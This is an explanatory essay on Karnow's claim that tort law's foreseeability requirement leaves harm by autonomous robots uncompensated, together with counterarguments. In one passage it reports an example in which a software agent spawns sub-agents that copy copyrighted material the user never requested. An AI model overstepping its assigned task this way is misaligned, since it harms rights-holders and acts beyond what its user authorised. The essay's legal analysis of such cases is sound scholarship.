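# Curtis Karnow's argument that traditional tort law fails for autonomous robots

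## The chapter, its author and the tort rules it tests

Curtis Karnow's *The application of traditional tort theory to embodied machine intelligence* (2013) is an essay on American tort law, the rules under which a person harmed by someone else's wrong can claim compensation. Karnow argues that traditional theories, such as negligence and strict liability, are "likely insufficient" to make the people and companies that sell or use autonomous robots pay for the harm those robots cause. The difficulty is foreseeability, the question of whether a reasonable person in the defendant's place would have anticipated the risk of this kind of harm.

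Karnow defines an autonomous robot as one that develops its own way of doing a task, so that its behaviour is hard to predict. He leaves out drones, armed or unarmed, because by his definition they were not autonomous when he wrote. He says only that traditional tort law will "likely" fail for autonomous robots, and he closes by speculating on how they might yet come under the old rules and change them in the process.

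Karnow wrote as a practitioner. He graduated from Harvard in 1974 and from the University of Pennsylvania's law school in 1977, clerked for the federal judge Louis Pollak and served as an assistant United States attorney. In private practice, according to Leonardo's *Curtis Karnow*, he specialised in antitrust, intellectual property, and computer and internet law, and he had published on liability for artificial intelligence as early as 1996. He then became a judge of the Superior Court of California in San Francisco, where he sat in the complex litigation department and for a time presided over the appellate division. BHBA's *Hon. Curtis Karnow (Ret.)* also credits him as co-author of California's leading treatise on civil procedure. He has since retired, and the governor filled his seat in October 2025, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *Lianne Dumas appointed to San Francisco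 Superior Court* (2025).

Karnow presented the paper at We Robot, a conference on robotics and law at Stanford Law School on 8 and 9 April 2013. The programme in Robohub's *We Robot* (2013) names Woodrow Barfield as the commentator and has "Machine Learning" in the paper's title where the published version has "Embodied Machine Intelligence". The final version came out in 2016 in *Robot Law*, edited by Ryan Calo, Michael Froomkin and Ian Kerr. It is the third chapter in the contents list from the publisher, Edward Elgar, right after one by F. Patrick Hubbard, who thinks existing law can cope.

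One accident with an ordinary machine illustrates nearly all the tort rules a reader needs to judge Karnow's claim. William Greenman's wife gave him a Shopsmith, a combined saw, drill and lathe, for Christmas in 1955. Two years later he bought the attachments to use it as a lathe and began turning a large piece of wood into a chalice. He had worked on the piece several times without difficulty when it flew out of the machine and struck him on the forehead, according to CALI's *Strict Products Liability*. Experts blamed the machine's design and construction. According to Past Paper Hero's *Greenman v. Yuba Power Prods., Inc*, a summary for law students, they testified that inadequate set screws had let vibration shift the tailstock, the part that holds the far end of the wood. Greenman sued the retailer and the manufacturer, Yuba Power Products.

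### Negligence

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. American state courts divide it into five elements, and the plaintiff normally has to prove them all. Yuba must have owed Greenman a duty of care and breached it by acting carelessly. The breach must be the factual cause of the injury, meaning that the injury would not have happened without it. It must also be the proximate cause, a requirement that limits liability for remote or unexpected consequences. Finally, Greenman must have suffered an injury that courts recognise. A blow to the head easily qualifies, but courts are less willing to hear claims for purely financial loss (Congressional Research Service, *Introduction to Tort Law*, 2023).

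Foreseeability matters to three of the five elements of negligence: duty, breach and proximate cause. Abungu (2026) explains in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* that early English law held wrongdoers liable for the direct consequences of their acts, whether or not anyone could have foreseen them. Foreseeability became central during the nineteenth century, as industry created more ways for strangers to hurt one another.

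Foreseeability has been used both to widen and to narrow the duty of care. Under an older rule, a manufacturer owed a duty only to the person who bought from it directly, which would have been an obstacle for Greenman, who had received his lathe as a gift. Judge Benjamin Cardozo of New York rejected that rule in *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), holding that a manufacturer could owe a duty to anyone whose injury was reasonably foreseeable. Twelve years later, in *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Co.*, he used foreseeability to rule against a plaintiff. A railway guard had accidentally caused a package of fireworks to fall and explode, injuring Helen Palsgraf, who was some distance away. Cardozo held that the railway owed her no duty because she was outside the zone of foreseeable danger. Judge Andrews, dissenting, thought that everyone owes a duty of care to everyone, and that foreseeability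 belongs under proximate cause.

The disagreement matters in practice because judges decide duty and juries decide the other two questions, so a plaintiff who loses on duty never reaches a jury. Most states still consider foreseeability when deciding duty, but courts in Arizona and Wisconsin, and more recently in New Mexico and Kentucky, have stopped doing so, roughly because foreseeability depends on the facts, which are for juries to decide.

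Even courts that keep foreseeability as a test differ over what the defendant had to foresee. Abungu, drawing on a survey of all American jurisdictions by the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi, reports that most courts look at the particular injury or risk in the case, while only a handful consistently consider the general range of harm that the defendant's conduct created. The choice can decide a case. A lathe maker could obviously foresee that a badly fastened machine might throw wood at its operator. But its engineers might honestly say they could not foresee that these particular screws would work loose under normal vibration, after several uneventful sessions, with a piece of this size. Both descriptions fit Greenman's accident, and much of the later argument about robots is over which kind of description a court should use.

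To decide breach, the jury compares what the defendant did with what a reasonable person would have done, given the likelihood and possible severity of injury and the precautions available. It must judge by what the defendant knew or should have known at the time, but the exact injury need not have been foreseeable. Cardi gives the example of two friends who get equally drunk and drive home; one hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. They are equally negligent because they exposed other people to the same range of dangers, though the damages differ enormously.

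An unexpected injury is more likely to defeat a claim on proximate cause. The usual test is whether the injury was of the same general nature as the risk that made the conduct careless, and most courts consider the specific plaintiff's specific injury at this stage. Greenman would meet the test because firm fastenings are meant to prevent wood from flying out of the lathe. Suppose instead that the wood had flown out of the workshop window and knocked over a lantern, starting a fire that burned down a house at the end of the street. The screws would be just as bad and would still be a factual cause of the harm, but Yuba could now argue that a lathe maker should not have been expected to foresee the type of harm, how it happened or who suffered it.

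### The Hand formula

How much care is reasonable? The best-known answer comes from a case about a barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C* broke from her moorings in New York Harbor after a tug's crew had rearranged the lines, drifted against a tanker whose propeller holed her, and sank with a cargo of flour. Her attendant had been away for 21 hours. Had he been aboard he could have called for help, and nearby tugs had the pumps to keep her afloat. The question for the federal appeals judge Learned Hand was whether the barge's owner had been careless in leaving her unattended. Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, made the owner's duty depend on the probability *P* that the barge would break away, the gravity *L* of the resulting injury and the burden *B* of adequate precautions. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

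*B* < *P* × *L*.

Suppose, using invented figures for the lathe, that stronger fastenings would add $2 to the cost of each machine, that without them one machine in 10,000 will injure its user, and that the average injury costs $60,000. Then *P* × *L* is $60,000 ÷ 10,000, or $6 a machine. The fastenings cost less than that, so leaving them out is negligent. If they cost $10 a machine, it would not be. Precautions seldom remove a risk entirely, so a more careful test compares their cost with the reduction in expected loss. If the stronger fastenings cut the risk to one in 40,000, the expected loss falls from $6 to $1.50, a reduction of $4.50, which still exceeds the $2 cost.

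With *B* and *L* fixed, omitting the precaution is negligent only if *P* is above one in 30,000, the point at which the burden equals the expected loss. Suppose the engineers have no accident records and can say only that the probability lies between one in a thousand and one in a million. The expected loss is then anywhere from $60 to six cents a machine. Omitting the precaution would be grossly careless at $60 and entirely sensible at six cents, and the formula gives no way to tell which applies.

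A claim can succeed without numbers, however. Hand put no figure on any of his three variables. He pointed to the short January days, the wartime traffic and the barges that tugs were constantly moving, and concluded that careless work by a tug's crew was "not beyond reasonable expectation". The owner should therefore have had someone aboard during working hours in daylight. Hand could reason that way because everybody in the harbour knew that barges break loose. If nobody has thought of a hazard, nobody can estimate *P* or *L*, or work out what a precaution against it would cost. A manufacturer in that position would argue that a reasonable person would have done the same.

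The formula is general background to American negligence law. In the literature on robots, Hubbard's reasoning draws on it implicitly, according to Erdélyi and Erdélyi's *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2020).

### Strict liability and defective products

Strict liability does not require proof of carelessness, so it seems the natural remedy when nobody was careless. Courts apply each of its several forms only in particular situations.

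One strict liability rule covers abnormally dangerous activities. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars of which Karnow is an elected member, publishes summaries of the common law called Restatements, which courts may adopt. Under its *Restatement (Third)*, as excerpted in Lewis & Clark Law School's *Strict Liability*, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a "foreseeable and highly significant risk" of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common usage. The law school's example is a farmer who burns off straw. About one in ten such fires escapes whatever precautions he takes, and the damage is then likely to be substantial. If a court finds that burning straw is not a common practice, he must pay for his neighbour's loss however careful he was. Home woodturning would meet neither condition, since many people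 do it and a well-made lathe poses little risk when used with care.

The previous Restatement used a longer list of factors, including the value of the activity. Simmons (2009) counts the removal of that factor among the most significant changes in the new version. Under this test, a defendant can no longer argue that the dangerous activity is also useful. But the first condition requires the risk to be foreseeable, so the rule does not cover a risk that nobody could have anticipated.

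Under tort law's separate rules for animals, the owner of a wild animal is strictly liable for the physical harm it does. The owner of any other animal is strictly liable only if the owner knew, or had reason to know, that the animal had dangerous tendencies abnormal for its kind.

The form that matters most to a manufacturer is product liability, the liability of makers and sellers for harm caused by defects. Traynor (1963), writing for the Supreme Court of California in the landmark case *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products, Inc.*, held that a manufacturer is strictly liable if it puts an article on the market knowing that buyers will use it without inspecting it for defects, and a defect then injures someone. Two years later the American Law Institute endorsed a similar rule, under which a seller is liable even if it "has exercised all possible care". The great majority of states adopted that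 rule.

What counts as a defect is therefore the central question. The Institute's 1998 Restatement on products, which CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition* quotes in full, distinguishes three kinds:

- A **manufacturing defect** is a departure from the product's intended design. Greenman's lathe would have one if Yuba had specified strong screws and the factory had fitted a cracked one.
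- A **design defect** exists when a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks of harm, and leaving it out makes the product not reasonably safe. If every Shopsmith left the factory with the same inadequate screws, exactly as the drawings required, the fault lies in the design.
- A **warning defect** exists when reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced the foreseeable risks, and their absence makes the product not reasonably safe. Yuba might have failed to tell users to check the screws before each session.

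The definitions of design and warning defects refer to "foreseeable risks," so liability for them, though nominally strict, still depends on what a manufacturer could have anticipated. Abungu maintains that foreseeability does not play the same structural role here as in negligence. That is fair about duty, since a product claim has no separate duty stage at which a judge might dismiss it, but foreseeability is still part of how these defects are defined.

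The definition of a manufacturing defect does not mention foreseeability. A cracked screw is a defect even if no inspection could have found it. But the injured person has to show that the product departed from its design, and a bad outcome may not be enough to prove that. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Ledesma* (2007), the owner of a nearly new pickup truck testified that it lurched and went out of control, and a jury awarded him damages. The Supreme Court of Texas ordered a new trial because the trial judge had not told the jury that it must find a deviation from Ford's specifications or planned output. The court explained that in Texas a malfunction alone does not generally prove a defect. Foreseeability can still matter in a product case, because the plaintiff must also prove that the defect was the proximate cause of the injury.

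Vicarious liability makes one party pay for a wrong that another has done. If a Yuba worker had carelessly left out a screw, Yuba would be liable as the employer, even if it had run its factory well. The doctrine requires a human wrongdoer, so it does not cover harm caused by a lathe without any human fault. When a machine harms someone and none of these rules makes any person or company liable, the victim bears the loss. Lawyers call this a liability gap.

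## Karnow's argument that unpredictable robots escape tort liability

Karnow expects truly autonomous robots to open a liability gap of this kind. Erdélyi and Erdélyi give a compact account of his reasoning, which comes to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Negligence and the various forms of strict liability make a company pay only for harm that was foreseeable.
2. An autonomous robot works out its own way of doing a task, and its behaviour arises from complex, non-linear interactions between the robot and an equally complex environment.
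3. Because of those interactions, nobody can foresee, in the sense that tort law requires, what the robot will do or what harm may follow.
4. Negligence and strict liability are therefore probably not enough to hold the companies that sell or use such robots liable for what the robots do.

If the premises are true, the conclusion follows. The first premise is a claim about law that fits some doctrines better than others. The second is about engineering, and a laboratory experiment supports it. The argument depends most on the third, because the harm a machine might do can be obvious even when its behaviour is unpredictable in detail.

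"Non-linear" means that effects are out of proportion to their causes, and a simple calculation shows how quickly this can make prediction fail. The calculation starts with a number *x* between 0 and 1, replaces it with 4*x*(1 − *x*), and repeats. Starting from 0.300, the tenth result is 0.043. Starting from 0.301, it is 0.620. The rule involves no chance, but a tiny error in measuring the starting point makes the forecast useless after ten rounds. A robot that reacts to its surroundings, changes them and then reacts to the change is in a similar loop involving far more numbers. However long the calculation runs, though, the result stays between 0 and 1, so it is possible to know the range of outcomes without knowing which one will occur.

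### What makes a robot autonomous

Karnow defines autonomous robots as those that generate their own heuristic, or working method for solving a problem, according to Nuno Sousa e Silva's 2016 review of *Robot Law*. A robot vacuum cleaner that always sweeps in a spiral is merely automatic. It would have generated a heuristic if it tried different routes, kept those that picked up the most dirt and arrived at a pattern its makers had never considered.

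Karnow places robots on a spectrum of autonomy, according to Sheriff's *Defining Autonomy in the Context of Tort Liability* (2021). Less autonomous robots solve their assigned task by rearranging existing modules, which can be physical parts or pieces of software. More autonomous ones build new modules out of smaller units and so, in effect, program themselves.

The drones of 2013 did not raise the legal problem that concerns Karnow. A remotely piloted aircraft has a human pilot, whose care or carelessness a court can examine in the usual way, and its autopilot holds a set altitude by a method its engineers chose.

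Karnow's distinction resembles the one computer scientists draw between older artificial intelligence and machine learning. Rachum-Twaig (2020), in *Whose Robot Is It Anyway?*, explains that designers of the older kind wrote specific instructions, so anyone could trace a machine's decision back to them. In machine learning, designers set a goal and the program develops its own instructions through repeated trials, so the designers may not know exactly how it reached the goal. Predictability still varies a good deal. A machine with a precise goal in a simple, stable environment is easier to predict than one with a vague goal among people and other machines. Training on examples that humans have labelled also tends to give more predictable results than letting the program sort unlabelled data.

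Rachum-Twaig defines the relevant AI as systems whose actions their designers cannot explain or cannot foresee. This risks circularity, because the definition excludes any machine whose conduct is foreseeable. Karnow avoids the problem by testing whether the robot generates its own heuristic, but he must still show that such a robot will also cause harm that nobody could have foreseen.

### The robot that evolved its own navigation

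Karnow's main example is an experiment in which a mobile robot developed its own way of getting around. A neural network, a set of simple units joined by adjustable connections, turned the robot's sensor readings into motor commands. Other researchers had evolved such controllers, mostly in simulations, but according to Sheriff, the whole process here took place on a physical robot without human intervention.

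The description closely matches an experiment that Dario Floreano and Francesco Mondada published in 1994. They used a Khepera, a palm-sized, two-wheeled robot with infrared sensors for detecting walls. They started with 80 random controllers, let each one drive the robot briefly around a looping corridor, and gave high scores to those that kept it fast, straight and away from the walls. High scorers were more likely to pass their settings on to the next generation, with some mixing and random changes. Over about 100 generations, the robot became good at circling the corridor without collisions. It also came to lead with the side that had more sensors, although the scoring did not favour either direction.

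That last habit is an example of emergent behaviour, which nobody programmed and which arises from the interaction of a system's parts and surroundings. In the passage that Karnow quotes, the experimenters stress that they neither designed the robot's behaviours in advance nor intervened during evolution. They write that although the robot's parts and the survival criterion are simple, "it is difficult to control and predict the robot's behavior" because of non-linearities and feedback connections in the controller.

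The experiment is good evidence for the second premise but much weaker evidence for the third. The experimenters could not predict how the robot would steer, but they knew what they were selecting for, and anyone could have guessed that the most likely accident was a bump. They also chose the scoring rule. If they had rewarded speed and forgotten about walls, a court could have called that careless without understanding the network's connections.

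### Negligence

Ryan Calo, an editor of *Robot Law*, gives the example in *Communications of the ACM* of a driverless hybrid car, which has a battery and a petrol engine. About a month after deployment, the car's software determines that it runs more efficiently if it starts the day fully charged. It therefore runs its engine overnight in the garage, and the fumes kill everyone in the household. The designers knew that the car might crash, or run out of fuel and strand a passenger, but they had never thought of carbon monoxide poisoning.

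Suppose relatives sue the manufacturer for negligence. In a state where judges consider foreseeability when deciding duty, the claim could fail before a jury hears it. If it survives, the relatives must show that the designers were careless. A device that stops the engine from starting in a closed garage might cost very little, but the designers would say they had no reason to estimate the danger. Kowert (2017), in *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions*, notes that an unforeseeable intervening event can make the probability in the Hand formula so low that a court cannot find a breach.

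The manufacturer can also argue at the proximate cause stage that there was a superseding cause, an intervening event so unforeseeable that it relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability. One of Kowert's examples is a railway that carelessly derailed a tank car and spilled petrol into a street in Kentucky. The court held in 1910 that the railway would escape liability if somebody had lit the petrol on purpose, but not if a man had ignited it by accident while lighting a cigar. When a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory, many later events could be superseding causes. In one of Kowert's hypotheticals, a robot butler trained by a racist owner attacks a black delivery driver. The developer would argue that the owner's teaching, not the software, was responsible.

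Kowert doubts that this defence will fully shield developers from liability. Courts have been abandoning superseding cause as a separate doctrine, and many now let juries divide the blame among several wrongdoers by percentage. The defence also fails when the intervening event is what the defendant should have guarded against. Kowert quotes Judge Richard Posner's example of a zoo that lets a tiger escape and cannot then blame the tiger for the mauling. The comparison weakens the defence for a company that sells a learning machine and puts no limits on what it can learn.

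Some cases support Karnow's argument, though one of the clearest is English. In *Doughty v. Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a cement cover fell into a cauldron of molten liquid and an explosion burned a worker. Huberman (2020), in *Tort Law, Corrective Justice and the Problem of Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, explains that the worker lost because the court thought a burn from splashing was foreseeable but a burn from an explosion was not. The House of Lords had taken a broader view of another burning accident the year before, so courts can go either way. A court that followed *Doughty* might say that the car's designers could foresee poisoning if a driver forgot to turn the engine off, but not if the car started its own engine.

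Huberman thinks it would not help to drop foreseeability from proximate cause and return to the older English rule that a wrongdoer pays for all direct consequences. The victim would still need to identify a wrongful act, and selling the robot is not wrongful unless it creates a foreseeable and unreasonable risk. Even if the victim could point to careless programming, it might be hard to show that the programming caused the harm, rather than something the robot encountered in its environment. This is a problem of factual cause, and it would exist even if every accident were foreseeable. Victims may therefore face more difficulty than Karnow's first premise suggests.

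### Abnormally dangerous activities

The rule on abnormally dangerous activities would let the relatives sue without proving carelessness, but it is unlikely to help them. Keeping a car in a garage is too common an activity to qualify, and the rule covers only risks that are foreseeable and highly significant. The rule already covers a company that knows its robots pose such risks, so Karnow cannot cite that situation as a gap in tort law.

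The foreseeability condition might be met even if a manufacturer does not know what its robot will do wrong, because it may still know that the robot will sometimes behave unexpectedly. Huberman asks whether deploying a machine with emergent capabilities could itself be the risk that makes the defendant liable, whatever the machine later learns. If so, the company foresaw the relevant risk when it shipped the robot.

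To impose liability without fault, a court must also find that the risk, described this broadly, is highly significant. It might find this for an untested industrial robot working near people, but probably not for a household robot with a good safety record, and one bizarre accident would not change that. The harm must also be of the kind that makes the activity so dangerous, which Huberman says is the same limit that proximate cause sets in negligence. For example, a farmer who burns straw is liable without fault if the fire spreads, but not if his parked water truck rolls into a neighbour's fence.

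### Does product liability need foreseeability?

Product liability is the most promising claim for the relatives. In this area, Karnow's first premise holds only for design and warning defects, which courts judge by foreseeable risks. The device that stops the engine is an obvious alternative design, but the manufacturer will reply that it had no reason to foresee the risk. It can give the same reply to a claim of inadequate warnings, since nobody can warn of a danger that nobody has thought of.

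That reply gets weaker with each accident. Once one family has died, every manufacturer of similar cars can foresee the danger, and a later family would have a strong claim if the design stayed the same. So the gap in liability for any particular behaviour should close after that behaviour first harms people. Karnow's problem is serious only if autonomous robots keep causing harm in new ways.

Manufacturing defects are the exception, because their definition does not include foreseeability. Erdélyi and Erdélyi nevertheless generalise that strict liability in common law countries requires the defendant to have been able to foresee at least the type of harm. Calo makes a similar claim about American courts. Both claims fit the rules more easily if they refer to proximate cause rather than the test for a defect.

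So the first premise is too broad. This weakens Karnow's conclusion less than one might expect, because a robot that has learned something dangerous may still conform to its design. In Calo's example, the manufacturer designed the car to find more efficient ways of operating, and it did. The relatives would probably lose a manufacturing defect claim because the factory built the car as designed, and the court would never consider foreseeability.

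Shrestha, in *Nature, Nurture, or Neither?*, draws a distinction that fits this result, between harms caused by human design, such as a flaw in the code or a user's modification, and harms caused by the AI's own judgment, which humans have influenced but not designed. The "own judgment" harms are hard to fit into the law on defective products.

Two arguments might still support a claim for a manufacturing defect. If the company's specification says that the engine must never run in an enclosed space, a car that runs its engine in one has departed from the specification, whatever the cause. And if each car learns separately, one that behaves unlike all the others resembles the occasional faulty unit that the rule was made for. Neither argument would work well against a company that specifies only a goal and installs the same software in every car, since the defect would then look like a design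 defect.

### How robots might come back within tort law

Karnow ends by speculating about how robots might become predictable enough for their actions to be "susceptible to traditional tort law". The ordinary rules could then apply to the people behind the robots, not to the robots themselves. Erdélyi and Erdélyi attribute a proposal along the lines of letting victims sue the robot to a different work of his, in which he favours a form of legal personality for robots. The liability chapters of *Robot Law*, as Sousa e Silva notes, deal only with human responsibility.

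One of Karnow's suggestions is to program robots with common sense, by which he means the general knowledge, intuitions and beliefs that most people in a given culture share at a given time. People predict one another's behaviour largely by relying on these shared beliefs. He also wants robots to be able to acquire, check and correct beliefs. A car with common sense would know that exhaust fumes are poisonous and that people may be asleep upstairs, and would leave its engine off. If it didn't, a court would have a standard for judging the car and its designers.

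The other route is experience, which Karnow suggests will make it easier for people to anticipate what robots will do and act accordingly. Foreseeability depends on what a reasonable person would expect, so it shifts as people learn. A court might one day expect a robot's owner to know the robot's typical mistakes, much as it expects a dog owner to know that dogs chase cats. Robots could therefore change how courts apply the old tests without changing the wording of those tests.

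Both suggestions could make autonomous robots less useful. People want these robots partly because they find methods that humans would not have thought of, and a robot that always behaved as its neighbours expected would do this less often. Familiarity may also be short-lived if a software update can change a robot's behaviour overnight. But for either suggestion to work, people would only need to foresee the dangerous things robots do.

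### Two machines of 2026

Today's driverless taxis partly meet Karnow's definition. Their engineers do not write an instruction for every situation on the road, and much of the taxis' skill comes from neural networks trained on examples of driving. But the operator decides what the taxis are for and where they may go, and can train and test new software before sending it to the whole fleet. A taxi run this way is less autonomous than the car in Calo's garage, which changed its habits on its own after a month with one household.

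The harm a taxi is likely to cause is also familiar. In another of Kowert's hypotheticals, a human driver swerves towards an autonomous car to see how it will react, and the car dodges into the next lane and hits somebody else. The chain of events is unusual, but it ends in a collision between cars, the most obvious risk. Calo treats an ordinary driverless collision as the easy case for the law. A taxi may therefore be autonomous enough to satisfy much of Karnow's second premise without giving much support to his third.

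A software agent, a program that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions on a computer, is closer to the far end of his spectrum. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) describe agents that search the web, write code and hand parts of a job to other agents. Commercial tools for programmers can now start a team of specialised agents from a single instruction. In the article's main example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent designs and launches several others to collect information, and they copy large amounts of copyrighted material, although the user never asked them to. An agent that writes its own tools and creates other agents is doing almost literally what Karnow describes as building modules from smaller units.

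The agent has no body, while Karnow's title refers to "embodied" machine intelligence, but this makes little difference to the argument about foreseeability. Rachum-Twaig sees no reason to treat physical robots as a special case in tort law, and Erdélyi and Erdélyi extend the foreseeability problem to disembodied systems.

Whether the machine is a physical robot or a software agent can matter a great deal to the victim. The 1998 Restatement defines a product by reference to "tangible personal property", as Mukherjee and Chang point out, so a developer could argue that an agent running on a distant server is not a product. Product liability also generally covers physical injury and property damage, as Rachum-Twaig notes, whereas a software agent is more likely to lose someone's money or expose their private information. A victim could therefore lose a product claim without anyone asking what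 the developer should have foreseen. The victim could still claim negligence, but courts are wary of purely financial losses there too, and the developer could argue, as Karnow does about robots, that the harm was unforeseeable.

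## The case that existing tort law can cope

The most direct reply to Karnow is that he describes the harm too narrowly when he calls it unforeseeable. The usual test for proximate cause requires only that the injury be of the same general type as the foreseeable risk, so an injury can meet the test even if nobody can foresee what an autonomous robot will do next.

The Supreme Court of Mississippi applied the rule to an unlikely accident in *United Novelty Co. v. Daniels* (1949). William Daniels was cleaning coin-operated machines with petrol in a small room where a gas heater burned with an open flame. A rat with petrol in its fur ran from one of the machines to the heater, caught fire and ran back to the machine, setting off an explosion that killed Daniels. No employer would have predicted that a rat would start the fire, but the court upheld a judgment for Daniels's family. Letting someone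 use petrol near an open flame is careless because of the risk of fire, and it made no difference how the flame reached the vapour.

Other courts have held injuries foreseeable after chains of events almost as odd. In one case Abungu cites, a collision sent a railway engine around a circular track until it injured a passenger in a second crash. In another, a taxi hit a building and loosened a stone, which killed a bystander while the taxi was being removed.

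A robot's maker may still be liable for harm caused by an unexpected manoeuvre if that kind of harm was foreseeable. If a warehouse robot generates a new route and crushes a worker's foot, proving that nobody predicted the route does little to help the maker's defence, because everyone knows that heavy moving machines can crush people.

The same rule defeats a claim when the type of harm is a surprise. Ryan Calo gives an example in *Communications of the ACM*. Liability for blasting is strict, so a company that uses explosives must pay if the vibrations bring down a nearby parking garage, even if it followed the best practice in its trade. But in 1954 a Washington court refused to make a company pay when blasting caused mink on a nearby farm to eat their young.

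### The car in the garage

In Calo's example of a hybrid car that teaches itself to run its engine overnight and poisons the household, the strength of the family's claim depends on how broadly the risk is described. The claim is good if the risk is described broadly, as a petrol engine running in a closed space and poisoning the people nearby. Carmakers have known about that danger for generations, and by May 2018, when Calo's article appeared, *The New York Times* had counted more than two dozen American deaths involving keyless cars that drivers had left running in garages. The claim is poor if the risk is described narrowly, as software discovering an advantage in starting the day with a full battery and switching on the engine by itself.

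The risk could be described even more broadly as cars hurting people, but then every injury involving a car would be foreseeable and the test would exclude nothing. Anyone who favours the broad view therefore needs a reason to stop at exhaust fumes. *Daniels* suggests describing the risk at the level at which a precaution would have worked. Keeping petrol away from flames prevents explosions whatever carries the flame. Similarly, a device that stops the engine in a closed garage prevents poisoning whether a forgetful driver or the software started it.

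Karnow could reply that the petrol and the flame in *Daniels* were a visible danger before the rat moved, whereas the car became dangerous only when its software changed how it ran. To find the designers negligent, a court would have to hold that they should have worked through the ways an engine can hurt people before letting software experiment with one. That seems a fair demand for an engine, whose dangers are few and familiar, but it is much harder to meet for a machine with a wide choice of actions.

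Calo agrees with each side about different machines. He is "reasonably convinced" that American common law will adapt to driverless cars, since courts have dealt with new technology for centuries. They have ruled, for instance, that a salvage company can take possession of a shipwreck by visiting it with a robot submarine. He treats an ordinary crash as an easy case but thinks the deaths in the garage are a hard one, because poisoning is not the kind of harm the designers had in mind. Courts may have to give up foreseeability as a limit on liability or accept "victims without perpetrators".

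Calo had already suggested, in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (2015), that foreseeability might come to matter less in tort law and risk management more, as in environmental and financial regulation. He therefore supports the case for existing law only for the first generation of robots. He may concede too much to the manufacturer in the garage example, since engineers understand exhaust fumes well. A harm as strange as the one to the mink would illustrate Karnow's problem better.

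### Hubbard and the balance of safety and innovation

Hubbard (2014), in *Sophisticated Robots*, also defends existing law, judging it by whether it fairly and efficiently balances protecting people from injury against encouraging useful machines. He rejects both the complaint that current law will leave victims without adequate compensation and the opposite complaint that fear of lawsuits holds back robotics. He thinks some doctrines may need to be applied differently or expanded, but that the system does not need fundamental change.

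By this standard, one uncompensated family does not show that the law has failed. Tort law has always left some accident victims to bear their own losses, partly to avoid discouraging useful activity. Karnow's argument would count against Hubbard only if autonomous robots left many victims uncompensated.

Hubbard's evidence about safety, however, comes from machines that engineers keep under tight control. They separate dangerous robots from people, make them stop when someone comes near, or leave a human in charge. Where a human is in charge, courts can find that person negligent. In 1949, for example, a federal court in Ohio held that the operator of a plane flying "under robot control" was negligent because he had not kept a proper lookout. Hubbard acknowledges that these limits make robots far less useful, and he asks whether society gives up too much for them. If engineers relax the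 limits, they will produce the kind of robots Karnow is writing about, and the old cases will be a weaker guide.

### Inferring carelessness from the accident

Even when the type of harm is obvious, someone injured by a complicated machine may be unable to show what went wrong inside it. Casey (2019), in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, argues that the victim can rely on the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* (Latin for "the thing speaks for itself") instead of finding the faulty line of code. The doctrine lets a jury infer negligence from an accident of a kind that does not normally happen without it. In the classic case, from England in 1863, a barrel fell from a warehouse window onto a passer-by, who had no way of knowing what had happened upstairs.

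Casey applies the idea to what he presents as the first lawsuit to accuse a robot of negligence. In December 2017 a driverless car operated by General Motors' subsidiary Cruise began to change lanes in San Francisco at 12 miles per hour. When a minivan ahead slowed down, the car moved back and clipped Oscar Nilsson, a motorcyclist who had ridden into the gap. The police blamed Nilsson, who sued the following month. Modern vehicles record such accidents in great detail, and Casey thinks these records can show who was at fault without anyone having to explain the software. The parties settled in 2018, so no jury tested the idea.

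Casey also warns against expecting too much from product liability. A plaintiff who alleges a defective design must still show fault, so Casey regards "strict" as a misnomer there and calls strict product liability a "zombie regime". Karnow also thinks product liability offers victims less than its name suggests, but the two disagree about negligence. Casey thinks negligence law can handle robot cases if courts are willing to draw inferences.

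One obstacle is that the plaintiff must normally show that the defendant had exclusive control of whatever caused the injury. Calo doubts that victims of robots can always do so, and he cites *Larson v. St. Francis Hotel* (1948). During San Francisco's celebrations of the end of the war with Japan, an armchair came out of a hotel window and hit a woman in the street. The court would not infer that the hotel was negligent, because guests also control the furniture. In a hospital, the manufacturer, several programmers and the staff may share control of the machines that treat a patient. A company that writes, updates and monitors the software for its own fleet of taxis has control more like that of the warehouse owner.

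A second obstacle, closer to Karnow's concern, is that the inference depends on experience. People know that barrels rarely fall out of windows unless somebody has been careless, but nobody has comparable experience of an accident that is the first of its kind. The car's records might show that it started its engine at two in the morning to charge the battery, but they would not show that its designers should have expected this. Casey's proposal therefore helps with proof but does not resolve the question of foreseeability.

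In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan proposes that courts add to negligence law a malfunction doctrine like the one in product liability, which lets a jury infer a defect from how a product failed. This would help people injured by a machine that plainly broke down, but it would not cover Calo's example, in which the car was working as intended.

### The decision to rely on an agent

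In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) applies the type-of-harm rule to artificial intelligence. A company can foresee that its system will make mistakes. If the system has a specific task, the company can also foresee roughly what those mistakes will do. For example, a diagnostic tool will misread scans, and a driverless car will hit things. Herbosch suspects that lawyers who find negligence unworkable are treating present systems as unpredictable in a way that only a far more general intelligence would be.

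Herbosch focuses on the human decision to rely on the machine rather than on what the machine did. He asks whether the system was suited to the job, how closely anyone supervised it, and whether that person could have checked its reasoning. A court can then use the Hand formula to compare the burden of more testing or supervision with the harm it would prevent. Herbosch even considers a system that recommends a radically new method its user cannot verify, much like the methods Karnow's robots invent. The court would ask whether adopting the method was careless in the circumstances, which it could decide without knowing how the machine arrived at it.

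Another of Karnow's suggestions, to treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, could matter more to victims. If courts agreed, a plaintiff could avoid the foreseeable-risk test for design defects but would still have to prove proximate cause. A company might reply that it chose the data deliberately, which would make the flaw a design defect.

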